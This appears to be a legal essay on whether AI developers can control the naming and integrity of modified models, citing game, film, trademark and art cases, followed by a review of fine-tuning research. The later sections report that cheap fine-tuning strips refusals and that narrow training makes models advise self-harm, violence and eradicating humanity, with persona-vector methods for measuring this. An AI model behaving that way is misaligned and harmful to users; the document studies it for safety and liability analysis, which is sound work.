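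Gijutsu Hyoronsha published an unofficial guidebook with a floppy disc. The disc held a replacement registration program without the upper limit on character ratings, and the book explained it in a chapter called "Making a Monster". Koei, the game's developer, argued that characters with ratings above that limit took the game outside the bounds it had set.

The judges accepted that feeding numbers into a program can sometimes amount to modifying it, but in this case they could not tell what the disc had modified. *Sangokushi III* could develop in endless ways, and unless the ratings were extreme, the judges saw no clear difference between games played with ratings below 100 and those played with ratings above it. Koei said it had planned a certain range of play, but an outsider could not objectively determine that range.

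Koei's marketing hurt its case. On the packaging, Koei invited buyers to "enjoy a story all your own", and in a manual it told them there was no fixed route to victory. Another passage gave 100 as the maximum rating, but the court doubted that this warning meant much beside those invitations. The main program also accepted higher ratings from any source other than Koei's registration program, and experienced users could enter them with ordinary debugging tools. Ratings of 228 or higher often froze the game, but the court dismissed this as a temporary problem that players could solve by restarting.

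The Osaka judges disagreed on two of these points. They held that Konami kept its integrity right even though its program had no check to reject excessive values, and even if outsiders could not recognise the limits Konami had in mind. The Supreme Court upheld their result without discussing either point. Differences between the two games may explain the outcomes better than any difference in legal principle. *Tokimeki Memorial* has a set beginning, a three-year timetable and a hero with a defined personality, while Koei sold its game on the promise that players could take it in any direction.

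Most open-weight models are closer to Koei's game, because their developers advertise how many things people can do with them. A list of prohibited uses next to an invitation to customise the model would look a lot like Koei's warning about the number 100. A developer would have a better case if it had released a model with one carefully described personality, such as a patient tutor for children, and published tests showing how consistently the model kept to it. The Osaka approach would also be much more favourable than the Tokyo one to open-weight developers, who have no reliable way to lock a model that runs on someone else's computer.

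### Sony v Datel

The main European ruling is *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe* (2024), usually called *Sony v Datel*, from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Datel sold software that ran alongside games on the PlayStation Portable, a handheld console. In the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge*, the software let players use the speed booster without limit and choose drivers they would otherwise have had to earn points to unlock.

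While a game runs, it keeps updating values, called variables, in the console's working memory. Datel's software overwrote some of these variables without changing the game's code, and the game carried on with the false values. Sony argued that this infringed its exclusive right to authorise alterations of a computer program, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court whether the law protected the variables.

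The EU court held that it did not. The EU directive on software protects a program's expression, which the court defined as the forms from which someone could reproduce the program, chiefly its source code (what programmers write) and object code (what the machine runs). Datel's values could not be used to reproduce the game, since they had an effect only when the player was already running it.

Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the court, had reached the same conclusion. He thought the variables resulted from what the player did, and compared them to the text of his own opinion, which is not part of the word processor used to write it. Sony had replied that the variables reflected the experience its programmers had planned. Szpunar thought that protecting them for that reason would mean protecting ideas. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024), he wrote that games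 companies wanted the broad protection given to programs for elements that could at most qualify for a weaker kind.

Sony's argument about the planned experience was close to the one that won in Japan, but the two rulings are compatible. Konami relied on a moral right in a game whose images and story the Japanese court regarded as the work, while Sony relied on an economic right in the program alone. The European Commission had urged the EU court to also consider the directive that covers other kinds of work, but the court declined because the German judges had not asked about it.

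The Federal Court of Justice ruled against Sony on 31 July 2025. Its official summary, printed in the German law journal Betriebs-Berater (2025), describes the variables as values that arise through the user's involvement while the game runs. On the same day, the court revived a publisher's claim against the makers of an ad blocker. Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway* explains that the ad blocker interferes with structures that a browser builds from a web page, and that these may contain code generated by the publisher's program rather than just data. *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not*, from the law firm TCI Law, adds that protection might extend to bytecode, an intermediate form of code that the browser turns into object code.

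A system prompt is most like Datel's values, because it affects the model only while the prompt is in use and nobody could rebuild the model from it. Weights come from the developer's own training and are a permanent part of what the developer releases. Anyone who has them and the code to run them has a complete working copy of the model. The EU court excluded the variables from protection only "in so far as" they did not allow such copying, so its ruling does not exclude weights. The ruling does not protect them either, because the court described code as instructions reflecting their author's intellectual creation, and nobody wrote the weights as instructions.

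### Whether weights are a protected work

*How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), from the French firm Dreyfus, says the copyright status of weights is uncertain because of a lack of case law. Chambers' guide for lawyers, *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), explains that EU law has no special right in an AI system as such, so lawyers have to assess each component separately. By contrast, WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems* advises that copyright protects only the code of a neural network.

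The main difficulty is authorship, because EU law protects a program only if it is its author's own intellectual creation. A developer chooses the training data, the design of the network and the answers to reward, but an algorithm sets the model's weights. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie or Machine Learning Models* examines whether machine-learning models meet the requirements of originality and authorship, and finds that a model might count as a computer program and still fall outside copyright.

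A developer could answer that photographers do not choose each pixel either, and that copyright protects their pictures because they decide on the framing and light. This comparison works better for a model's character than for its general knowledge, because developers often write or select examples of how they want a model to respond, while much of its knowledge comes from vast collections of text that other people wrote.

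EU law also protects databases, but Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases* suggests that weights lack the systematic arrangement a database needs. A search function can find any number in the file, but the number means nothing to the person who finds it. Even if weights did qualify, the separate EU database right would protect the developer's investment but not its honour or reputation.

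A recent UK judgment found that an AI model's weights do not store or reproduce the works used to train it. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* reports that the ruling depended on seeing weights as statistical descriptions of patterns in a data set. That makes weights sound more like measurements than an author's expression, but it does not settle whether they are a work in their own right.

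### Statutes that leave software out

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 excludes computer programs, and works that a computer generates without a human author, from the rights of attribution and integrity. A developer that argues its model's weights are protected as a program therefore loses these rights, but it also risks losing them if it argues that the weights are something else, which the training algorithm produced.

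In a patent case about a tool for recommending music, the English Court of Appeal held that a neural network should be treated like any other computer program, as Bond reports in *AI Is Just a Computer Program After All*. A court hearing a copyright claim would not have to follow that decision, but might find it persuasive.

The US Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 covers paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs produced for exhibition, but only if they exist as a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200. It excludes electronic publications and works made for hire, which include most of what employees create in their jobs. Model weights that a company's staff produced and thousands of people downloaded meet almost none of these conditions.

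French law gives software authors a limited integrity right. Under Article L121-7 of the intellectual property code, which French Business Law gives in English, an author cannot oppose changes by someone who has acquired the right to modify the software, unless the changes harm the author's honour or reputation. The article also denies software authors the French right to recall a work, so a developer could not use that right to withdraw weights it regretted releasing. A contract can give the author better terms.

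It is less clear that an AI company could use the French right. The *Code de la propriété intellectuelle*, as published by Legifrance, attaches moral rights to the author as a person and makes them inalienable. When employees write software, only the economic rights pass to their employer, which suggests that the engineers would have to bring the claim. But the code has a separate rule for "collective works", which a company initiates, directs and publishes under its own name, and in which the individual contributions merge into the whole. This description fits large AI models fairly well. The rule gives the company "the rights of the author", with no stated exception for moral rights.

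Companies can hold moral rights in Japan. Konami's employees created *Tokimeki Memorial* as part of their jobs, Konami released it under its own name, and Spec Computer did not dispute that Konami held the moral rights. Konami could not have brought the claim in Australia, where only individuals can hold these rights.

### Permission to modify

Even in Japan or France, a developer that published its weights so that people could change them has a weak complaint against a modifier. The Japanese integrity right protects authors against changes they did not intend, and a developer that invites fine-tuning plainly intends some changes. The statute also permits changes that let a program run more effectively, and changes that are unavoidable given the nature of a work and what people use it for. A company that fine-tunes a model on its repair records could rely on the developer's invitation without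 needing either exception.

This answer is weaker when the modifier has made the model produce vicious output. Under Article L121-7 of French law, an author who has given someone the right to modify software can still object to changes that damage the author's honour or reputation. The article refers to people who acquired the modification right by assignment. Someone who downloaded weights under a free licence may have acquired less, and it would be odd if they had more freedom to damage the author's reputation.

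An open licence can also set conditions. In the French dispute *Entre Ouvert vs ORANGE* (2024), the claimant distributed its login software free under the GNU General Public License, a common open-source licence, and sold a commercial licence to customers whose intended use was incompatible with the free one. Like ABC, a modifier who breaks the terms of a free licence has weaker grounds for claiming consent.

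The developer's best reply is that it can let others change its work without agreeing to how they label the result. McCallum consented to alterations and still won on the credits. French law supports the distinction, since the code lists respect for an author's name separately from respect for the work. A developer could accept that a hostile derivative model was lawful to make and still demand that the publisher stop describing it as the developer's model. It would need to prove that the label misled people about who was responsible for the model's behaviour, but not that the change was large.

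This reply does not help a developer whose name the modifier has already removed, and it is awkward for a developer whose own licence requires modifiers to keep the name.

A developer suing over an altered model would probably have the best chance in Japan, where a company can hold the integrity right and the Supreme Court has found that a set of stored numbers expressed a personality. The developer would still have to show that its weights expressed something of its own and that its licence did not cover the change. France offers a narrower claim for changes that harm the author's reputation, if weights count as software there. In the United Kingdom and the United States, the statutes leave almost no room for a claim. For now, the integrity right gives developers a way of reasoning about altered models and, in one or two countries, an untested claim against the modifier, but no defence if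 an injured person sues them.

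## Court decisions on when an altered work may still carry its author's name

A developer that lets anyone change its model may still object to the name under which someone sells the altered version. US courts have heard similar complaints from a novelist, a sculptor and a spark plug manufacturer. The decisions depended largely on what buyers would understand from the label, and some of the disputed labels neither simply kept the name nor dropped it entirely.

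### "Stephen King's" and "based upon"

In 1978 the novelist Stephen King sold the film rights to "The Lawnmower Man", a short story of about ten pages. In the story, a homeowner hires a man to cut his grass. The man turns out to be an agent of the god Pan and kills the homeowner with a lawnmower he steers with his mind. The contract allowed the buyer to add to the story, cut parts of it and change its plot, characters and theme.

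Allied Vision, a British production company, later acquired the rights and made a two-hour film with a largely different plot. In the film, a scientist uses virtual reality to raise the intelligence of Jobe, a simple young man who mows lawns. Jobe turns violent and, near the end, kills a neighbour with a mower. King had no part in making the film, but Allied and its American distributor, New Line, advertised it as "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man" and as "based upon" a story by him.

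King objected to the first credit in October 1991, as soon as he read about the film, and sued over both credits the following May. A trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against any use of his name. In *King v. Innovation Books* (1992), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit kept the ban on the "Stephen King's" credit but allowed the "based upon" credit.

Film-makers call the first form a possessory credit. The court accepted that it refers, at least, to someone who had some involvement in the film or approved it. King had no involvement in the film and had not approved it, so the credit was false on its face and he did not have to prove that it confused anyone. He had some evidence of confusion anyway, because reviewers had blamed him for the film. The court thought the harm in such cases is often that the public holds a person responsible for something he did not control,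 even if he cannot point to a particular financial loss.

King's contract allowed almost any change to the story, but it did not allow Allied to use his name fraudulently. Permission to alter the work, like McCallum's consent to changes in his film, did not settle whose name the altered work could carry.

On the second credit, the trial judge had relied heavily on how little of the film came from the story. The appeals court thought the judge should have put more weight on how much of the story appeared in the film. If a two-hour film spends six minutes on eight pages of a ten-page story, it has used 80 per cent of the story, but the story accounts for only 5 per cent of the film. If the second figure decided the matter, a court could find a "based upon" credit misleading even though the producer had used nearly all of the story, because unrelated scenes made up the rest of the film.

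Allied's film kept the killing, which the court regarded as the apparent core of King's story. The victim had the same name in the story and the film, the police found his remains in the same birdbath, and the two officers had much the same conversation. After a screening, King had written to his agent that "the core of my story, such as it is, is in the movie". The court added that King would have had cause to complain if Allied had left out the "based upon" credit.

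The same measurement suits AI models, because a modifier can add a lot to a model without removing anything. If someone adds 30 billion new weights to a model of 8 billion and leaves the old ones untouched, the original makes up only 21 per cent of the new model, but all of it is still there. By the reasoning in *King*, it would be fair to describe the new model as "based on" the original.

But the court considered quality as well as quantity. If fine-tuning has changed a model's character, "based on" would accurately describe how the modifier built the model but could mislead buyers about how it behaves. The court left room for this objection by allowing for "persuasive countervailing facts and circumstances". King lost on this point partly because he had little evidence that the public misunderstood the credit, so a developer with a survey of what users expected from the name might do better.

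Complaining early would also help. The companies argued that King had waited too long, but the court noted that he had objected repeatedly and that they had delayed showing him the film. A New Line executive had written that the company did not want him to see the film before it opened.

### Reconditioned spark plugs

The standard for a possessory credit in *King* is strict when applied to small changes to an AI model. Someone who compresses a model to run on a laptop has altered it without the developer's involvement, yet most people would still call it the developer's model. Trademark law has a more lenient rule for goods repaired by someone other than the manufacturer.

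The US Supreme Court set out that rule in *Champion Spark Plug Co. v. Sanders* (1947). The defendants collected used Champion spark plugs, reconditioned them and sold them with the word "Champion" still on them. They stamped "Renewed" on each plug in small, sometimes almost illegible blue letters on a black background, and left their business name and address off the cartons. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that they had infringed the trademark, but Champion also wanted them to remove its name from the plugs.

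The Supreme Court let the sellers keep the Champion name on their reconditioned spark plugs. Justice Douglas compared the plugs to a second-hand Ford with reground valves, which its seller can still call a Ford. The reconditioned plugs performed less well than new ones, but he thought this did not matter as long as buyers knew what they were getting and did not blame Champion for the wear or the repairs. He wrote, "Full disclosure gives the manufacturer all the protection to which he is entitled." The order he approved required a clearly visible "Repaired" or "Used" on each plug. If the sellers named the original make on their packaging or in advertising, they also had to make clear that the plugs were used and reconditioned, and give their own name and address.

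Douglas also recognised that a repair might be "so extensive or so basic" that the original name would be a misnomer, even with the word "repaired" beside it. He did not have to say when a repair would go that far, because the defendants had only restored the plugs, as far as possible, to their original condition and had not given them a new design.

His use of "or" is helpful for fine-tuning because it covers two kinds of change. Heavy further training may be extensive, while a small data set that makes a helpful model vicious may change something basic. In the second case, adding "fine-tuned" to the name would do little to correct a buyer's expectations, since most fine-tuned models are not vicious. Fine-tuning is less like a repair than compression is, because it usually aims to make a model do something new. Even a modest fine-tune therefore needs a label that describes the change.

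### No general right to a credit

Both *King* and *Champion* concerned sellers who used a name. Sellers who leave the name off have faced much less risk under US trademark law since the Supreme Court decided *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* in 2003.

Fox did not renew its copyright in *Crusade in Europe*, a 1949 television series about the Second World War, and the copyright expired in 1977. In 1995 the video company Dastar copied the series, cut it to slightly more than half its length, added a new opening and chapter introductions, and sold it under a new title as its own production. Fox and its licensees complained that Dastar had passed off their work as its own.

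The Lanham Act forbids false statements about the "origin" of goods. Justice Scalia held that "origin" means the producer of the physical goods on sale, not the author of the ideas or expression in them. Dastar had made the videotapes, so it was their origin. A broader reading would have given authors a permanent right to credit, even after their copyright had expired. It would also have made the carefully limited attribution right in the Visual Artists Rights Act pointless.

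Scalia also worried about how far back a seller would have to trace a work to give proper credit. A video of the film *Carmen Jones* might need to credit the studio, the writer of the musical it was based on, the composer of the earlier opera and the author of the original novel. Derivative models can have equally long histories, since modifiers often fine-tune or combine models that others have already altered. And a seller who did give credit might face a claim that the credit implied the original author's approval.

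This ruling makes it hard for a developer to use US trademark law against a company that builds on its model without saying so, as Cursor did with Composer 2. The developer would have to rely on its licence. Scalia said Fox would have had a good claim if Dastar had simply bought and repackaged the tapes. It is unclear how that applies to weights, because everyone who downloads them makes a new copy.

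A developer whose name appears on an altered model is in a better position. Barnhardt and Heavner (2008), in *Cutting Works to Size*, note that several courts since *Dastar* have suggested that an author might still have a claim if a seller implies that the author approved a substantially modified work. They also point to the Lanham Act's separate false advertising rule, which covers misleading statements about a product's nature or qualities. That rule might suit a vicious model sold under a respected name particularly well, because the developer could complain about how the model behaves without arguing over who counts as its origin. They warn that courts usually order the seller to stop or add a disclaimer rather than pay damages.

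### The right to withdraw a name

King had not made the film that carried his name. The Visual Artists Rights Act goes further and lets some artists take their names off works they did make. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 106A* (2021), an artist can prevent the use of her name on a work that has been distorted, mutilated or otherwise modified in a way that would harm her honour or reputation. The act does not cover AI models, but it separates this right from the right to prevent the alteration itself, which is in another paragraph.

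Under the act's exception for conservation, a change that results from conservation is not a distortion unless gross negligence caused it, but the exception refers only to the paragraph on the integrity right. Read literally, the act lets an artist who cannot prevent a careful restoration keep her name off the restored work if the restoration would harm her reputation. The next exception, which concerns reproductions, does mention the right to withdraw a name, so Congress evidently knew how to limit that right.

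The American artist Cady Noland has tested these rules more than once. In November 2011, a few days before Sotheby's was to auction her 1990 work *Cowboys Milking*, she inspected it, decided it was too badly damaged and disowned it. Sotheby's withdrew it from the sale. According to the Center for Art Law, another of her works had sold for $6.6 million the day before. The owner, the dealer Marc Jancou, filed a $26 million lawsuit, but courts dismissed his claims against both Noland and Sotheby's.

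In *Marc Jancou Fine Art Ltd. v Sotheby's, Inc* (2013), the New York Appellate Division, First Department, relied on Sotheby's contract, which let the auction house withdraw a work if it had any doubt about the attribution "in its sole judgment". The court found that the artist Cady Noland's demand, together with a report of damage and restoration, justified the withdrawal. Neither the trial court nor the appeals court decided whether Noland had validly disowned the work, according to Grossman LLP's *Disclaimer By Artist Cady Noland Sparks Another Lawsuit*.

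Jancou's lawyer complained that letting artists decide how much damage is too much was like "putting the fox in charge of the hen house". A developer facing a claim for damages has less reason to avoid disowning a fine-tuned model than an artist has to avoid disowning a damaged work, because the artist risks lowering the value of her own art.

Noland's second dispute concerned *Log Cabin*, a wooden sculpture of the front of a cabin with an American flag. The German collector Wilhelm Schürmann bought it in 1990, stained it with her permission and lent it to a museum in Aachen, which kept it outdoors for about ten years. The logs rotted, and in December 2010 a conservator recommended replacing them. Schürmann and a Berlin gallery ordered new ones from the Montana company that had supplied the originals, which used the same blueprint and variety of wood.

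The Ohio collector Scott Mueller agreed to buy the rebuilt sculpture in 2014 for $1.4 million. His contract, attached to his *First Amended Complaint* (Mueller, 2016), disclosed the new logs and let him return the sculpture for a full refund if Noland disowned it within twelve months. According to the complaint, an adviser on the sale had sent Mueller's agent a photograph with the comment "exactly the same nothing to argue about". Noland faxed Mueller a handwritten note that read "This is not an artwork" and objected that nobody had consulted her. She also told his agent that anyone who showed or sold the sculpture must disclose that it contained unoriginal materials and that she did not approve of it.

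The gallery that sold the sculpture returned $600,000, and Mueller sued for the remaining $800,000. Gilbert (2016) reports in *Lawsuit over Cady Noland's Log Cabin dismissed* that the court dismissed the claim because he had gone more than a year without serving the gallery with the complaint.

Noland then brought her own suit, *Noland v. Michael Janssen Gallery Pte., Ltd et al* (2020), and lost in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. The sellers had rebuilt the sculpture in Germany, where US copyright law did not apply, and buying logs in Montana was not in itself an infringement. Sending photographs and plans to potential American buyers was fair use. The Visual Artists Rights Act did not protect the sculpture either, because Noland had made and sold it before the act took effect in June 1991.

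To get round the last problem, Noland argued that the later staining had created a new work that the act did protect. Judge Oetken replied that the author of any such work would be Schürmann, who had thought of staining the sculpture and had done it. Noland's permission did not change that. The reply addressed only one argument, but it supports the view that a modifier who plans and carries out a fine-tune is the author of what it adds, even under a permissive licence. Grant (2020) reports in *Court dismisses Cady Noland's lawsuit against collector and dealers* that the ruling left open whether conserving a work without the artist's approval can breach the act.

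By the standard in *Champion*, the rebuilt cabin might still be a *Log Cabin*, since the new parts restored the old design. Noland evidently thought that the original logs, or at least her own approval, mattered more than the design. Buyers of art often care about such things. Most buyers of AI models are probably more like buyers of spark plugs, who rarely do, because they want a model that behaves as its name leads them to expect.

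Noland never won a ruling that either work could no longer carry her name, but she stopped one auction and triggered the refund clause in the other sale. A developer's public disavowal could have similar commercial effects if its customers or model-hosting sites took it seriously. Removing an author's name can also hurt the author. The Center for Art Law's *VARA Claim for the Right of Paternity* describes a 2010 lawsuit by the sculptor David Ascalon, who alleged that a contractor had taken his name off a Holocaust memorial while refurbishing it.

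### Three labels for AI models

These decisions suggest three ways to label a model, though no court has adopted them for AI.

A model can still be presented as the developer's own if nobody has changed it, if the developer made or approved the changes, or if the changes only repackage it and the seller discloses them. Compression usually falls under the last case, as long as the seller mentions any loss of quality.

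A model is a disclosed derivative if someone else has changed how it behaves but a substantial part of the original survives. Its label should name the original model and whoever modified it, and describe the change, for example "based on Model X, further trained by Company Y on repair records". Company Y's name should be more prominent than Model X's, as the trial judge in *Champion* required for the reconditioner's name.

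A product should not bear the developer's name if the change is so basic that the name would mislead buyers even with a disclosure, or if too little of the original survives. The modifier should still record the base model in the technical documentation so that engineers can trace faults. Douglas quoted an earlier opinion in which Justice Holmes wrote that a trademark does not prevent people from using a word "to tell the truth".

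| Modification | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| New system prompt | The developer's model, with a note that another company wrote its instructions; no developer's name on the persona if the prompt makes it abusive |
| Industrial fine-tuning | Disclosed derivative |
| Hostile fine-tuning | No developer's name on the product; base model recorded in the documentation |
| Refusal removal | Disclosed derivative that states the removal prominently; no developer's name if refusals were central to the original |
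| Renamed model | Disclosed derivative if much of the original survives, although US trademark law probably does not require the credit |

Refusal removal is the hardest change to classify. The name "Model X with refusals removed" is accurate and lets buyers know what to expect, but it also uses the developer's reputation to sell what the developer tried to prevent. Under *Champion*, a court would probably allow the name because the seller has disclosed the change, unless the developer could show that the refusals were basic to what it had sold as Model X.

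### Liability without the name

A developer can be at fault for a defect that remains after a model is renamed, just as a carmaker can be at fault for defective brakes that remain in a rebuilt car. Suppose a developer trains a model in a way that causes it to write insecure code. Another company could fine-tune the model to change its tone, rename it and sell it to people who have never heard of the developer, and the model might still write the same insecure code.

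If a developer's liability ended when a modified model no longer carried its name, the developer could escape liability by writing a licence that required every modifier to rename the model. People whom the model later injured would then have no claim against the developer because of a contract they had never seen. A developer may have good reasons to require a new name, such as avoiding confusion among its customers, but those reasons have nothing to do with whether it released the model with a dangerous fault.

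A developer that disowns a modified model can help a person injured by it to bring a claim. *Attr. To The Cowboys Milking Master* (2013) observes that Noland had to claim sole authorship of *Cowboys Milking* before she could use the act to disown it. Similarly, a developer that complains about someone else's changes to its model confirms that it made the original, which the injured person might otherwise struggle to prove.

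An author's name on an altered work does not prove that the author is at fault for harm it causes, either. Noland's name was on the rebuilt *Log Cabin* when it went on sale, but nobody had told her about the rebuilding. If a badly attached new log had fallen on a visitor, it would have been strange to blame her, and the visitor would have needed to know who rebuilt the cabin. A label that names an AI model's modifier as well as its developer gives an injured person that information and possibly a second party to sue.

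## Experiments on how far fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour

In *Champion*, the US Supreme Court recognised that some changes to a product are so basic that its original name would mislead buyers. Experiments can show when fine-tuning changes an AI model that much. Researchers fine-tune copies of one model on different data and ask every copy the same questions. If only the training data differed, the data must have caused any difference in behaviour too large to be chance.

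The first such studies looked at refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a modifier can train away most of a model's refusals cheaply and with very little data. They also found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals unintentionally. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular collection of harmless instructions, the share of prohibited requests whose responses received the most harmful rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. The rate before fine-tuning also depended on the system prompt, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it was only 1.8 per cent under a different one.

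### Emergent misalignment

A model without refusals may still behave well until someone asks it for something harmful. But in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow task had made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. GPT-4o was a closed OpenAI model, but customers could fine-tune it through the company's own service. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity.

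Betley's team also trained models on control data. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Another control set kept the flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the apparent intention behind it must have mattered.

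The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that training on bad advice can also make a model broadly misaligned. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they made one data set of correct answers, one of subtly wrong answers and one of obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on the correct ones. A version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user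 needed money quickly. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, so a modifier who only reads quickly through its training data may miss the problem.

Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This model was not broadly malicious despite its lack of refusals, but it became so after fine-tuning on the wrong answers. Losing refusals and becoming broadly malicious are therefore different changes, though both make a model less safe.

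Other fine-tuned models have given misaligned answers more often than Betley's. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three deliberately misaligned models, trained on medical, financial and sports data. On 168 prompts outside their training subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

### Which models are susceptible

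Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained each open-weight model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two seeds (numbers that set the random choices made during training). The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model's completion described ending the friendship, while after training on insecure code, the same model's completion described threatening the person with a gun and shooting.

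GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did so with both random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 points worse after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code with one seed, and 4.42 points worse with the other. For Qwen3-235B, the gaps were 1.02 and 1.21 points. Three more models showed a statistically significant effect with only one seed. A modifier could therefore fine-tune a model the same way twice and get a misaligned model only once.

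Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 data sets already known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items, and left out items on the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

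If a model deceives in 10 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 28 per cent afterwards, the shift is 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.20. A shift of 1 means the model now always misbehaves. The table gives Domingues and colleagues' averages over all 13 data sets, with the change in each model's score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Change in capability (percentage points) |
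|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the effect depends on model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights, while Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link with size and found large shifts in small models. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Training on insecure code seems to have little effect on smaller models, whereas training on bad advice has a strong one. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42 per cent after training on medical data.

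Domingues and colleagues suspect that they got a near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B because their LoRA settings left an important part of its unusual architecture untouched. A modifier using a different method might have more success, so a developer would need to test other methods before citing the result as evidence that the model is robust.

Some later results complicate Betley's. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-weight model on both versions of the flawed code. The model gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the educational version, against 1.8 to 5.2 per cent after training on the ordinary insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. They also found that further training appeared to reverse it quickly largely because of differences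 in the length of the answers.

Fine-tuning on flawed data can make a model misaligned, but whether it does depends on the model, the data and the length of training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of models during training and found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the task performance. A modifier that kept training long after its model had learned the task would therefore share the blame with a developer that released a fragile model.

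### How persona vectors measure a shift in character

The experiments above test a model through its answers. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which measure a shift in character inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Activations change with every text, whereas the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

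Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find the vector for a trait such as evil:

1. Write instructions that bring out the trait, and others that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both sets of instructions. Chen's procedure uses 20 questions and five wordings of the instructions.
3. Have another AI model score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that are incoherent or fail to follow the instructions.
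4. For each remaining answer, average the activations at one chosen layer over all the tokens.
5. Subtract the average for the answers without the trait from the average for the answers with it. The result is the persona vector, v.

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, a tester gives the original and the derivative model the same neutral questions and records the average activations of each. The shift in the trait is the part of the change that lies along v:

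shift = (h_after − h_before) · v / |v|

Here h stands for the average activations and |v| for the length of the vector. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. If v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a change in activations of (2, 1) gives a shift of (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. A change of (4, −3) gives a shift of zero, because that change is unrelated to the trait.

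Researchers can test whether the vector affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while the model generates text. According to Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the trait then grows almost in proportion to the amount added. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that subtracting the vector could help correct unwanted shifts after fine-tuning.

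The method can fail when a model refuses to express the trait being measured. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried it on 53 traits in two open-weight models. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil answers, so the researchers could not calculate an evil vector from it and had to use one from a fine-tuned version. A developer with a very well-behaved model may therefore be unable to record a baseline for the trait it would most want to track.

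### Whether the bad character was already there

Persona vectors also bear on authorship, because they suggest that fine-tuning often strengthens a persona the model could already produce. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked the open model OLMo-3-7B through its original training. They could extract vectors for traits such as evil after about 0.22 per cent of that training, and these vectors still worked on the finished assistant.

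Wang and colleagues reached a similar view of GPT-4o using a different method, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features that people can try to interpret. One feature responded most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

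Before fine-tuning a model, Nadaf identified a small set of directions linked to reckless and cautious speakers. Blocking those directions during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate of misaligned answers to as high as 45.4 per cent. The evidence is strong but covers only one model, and the blocking also stopped that model from learning the narrow task.

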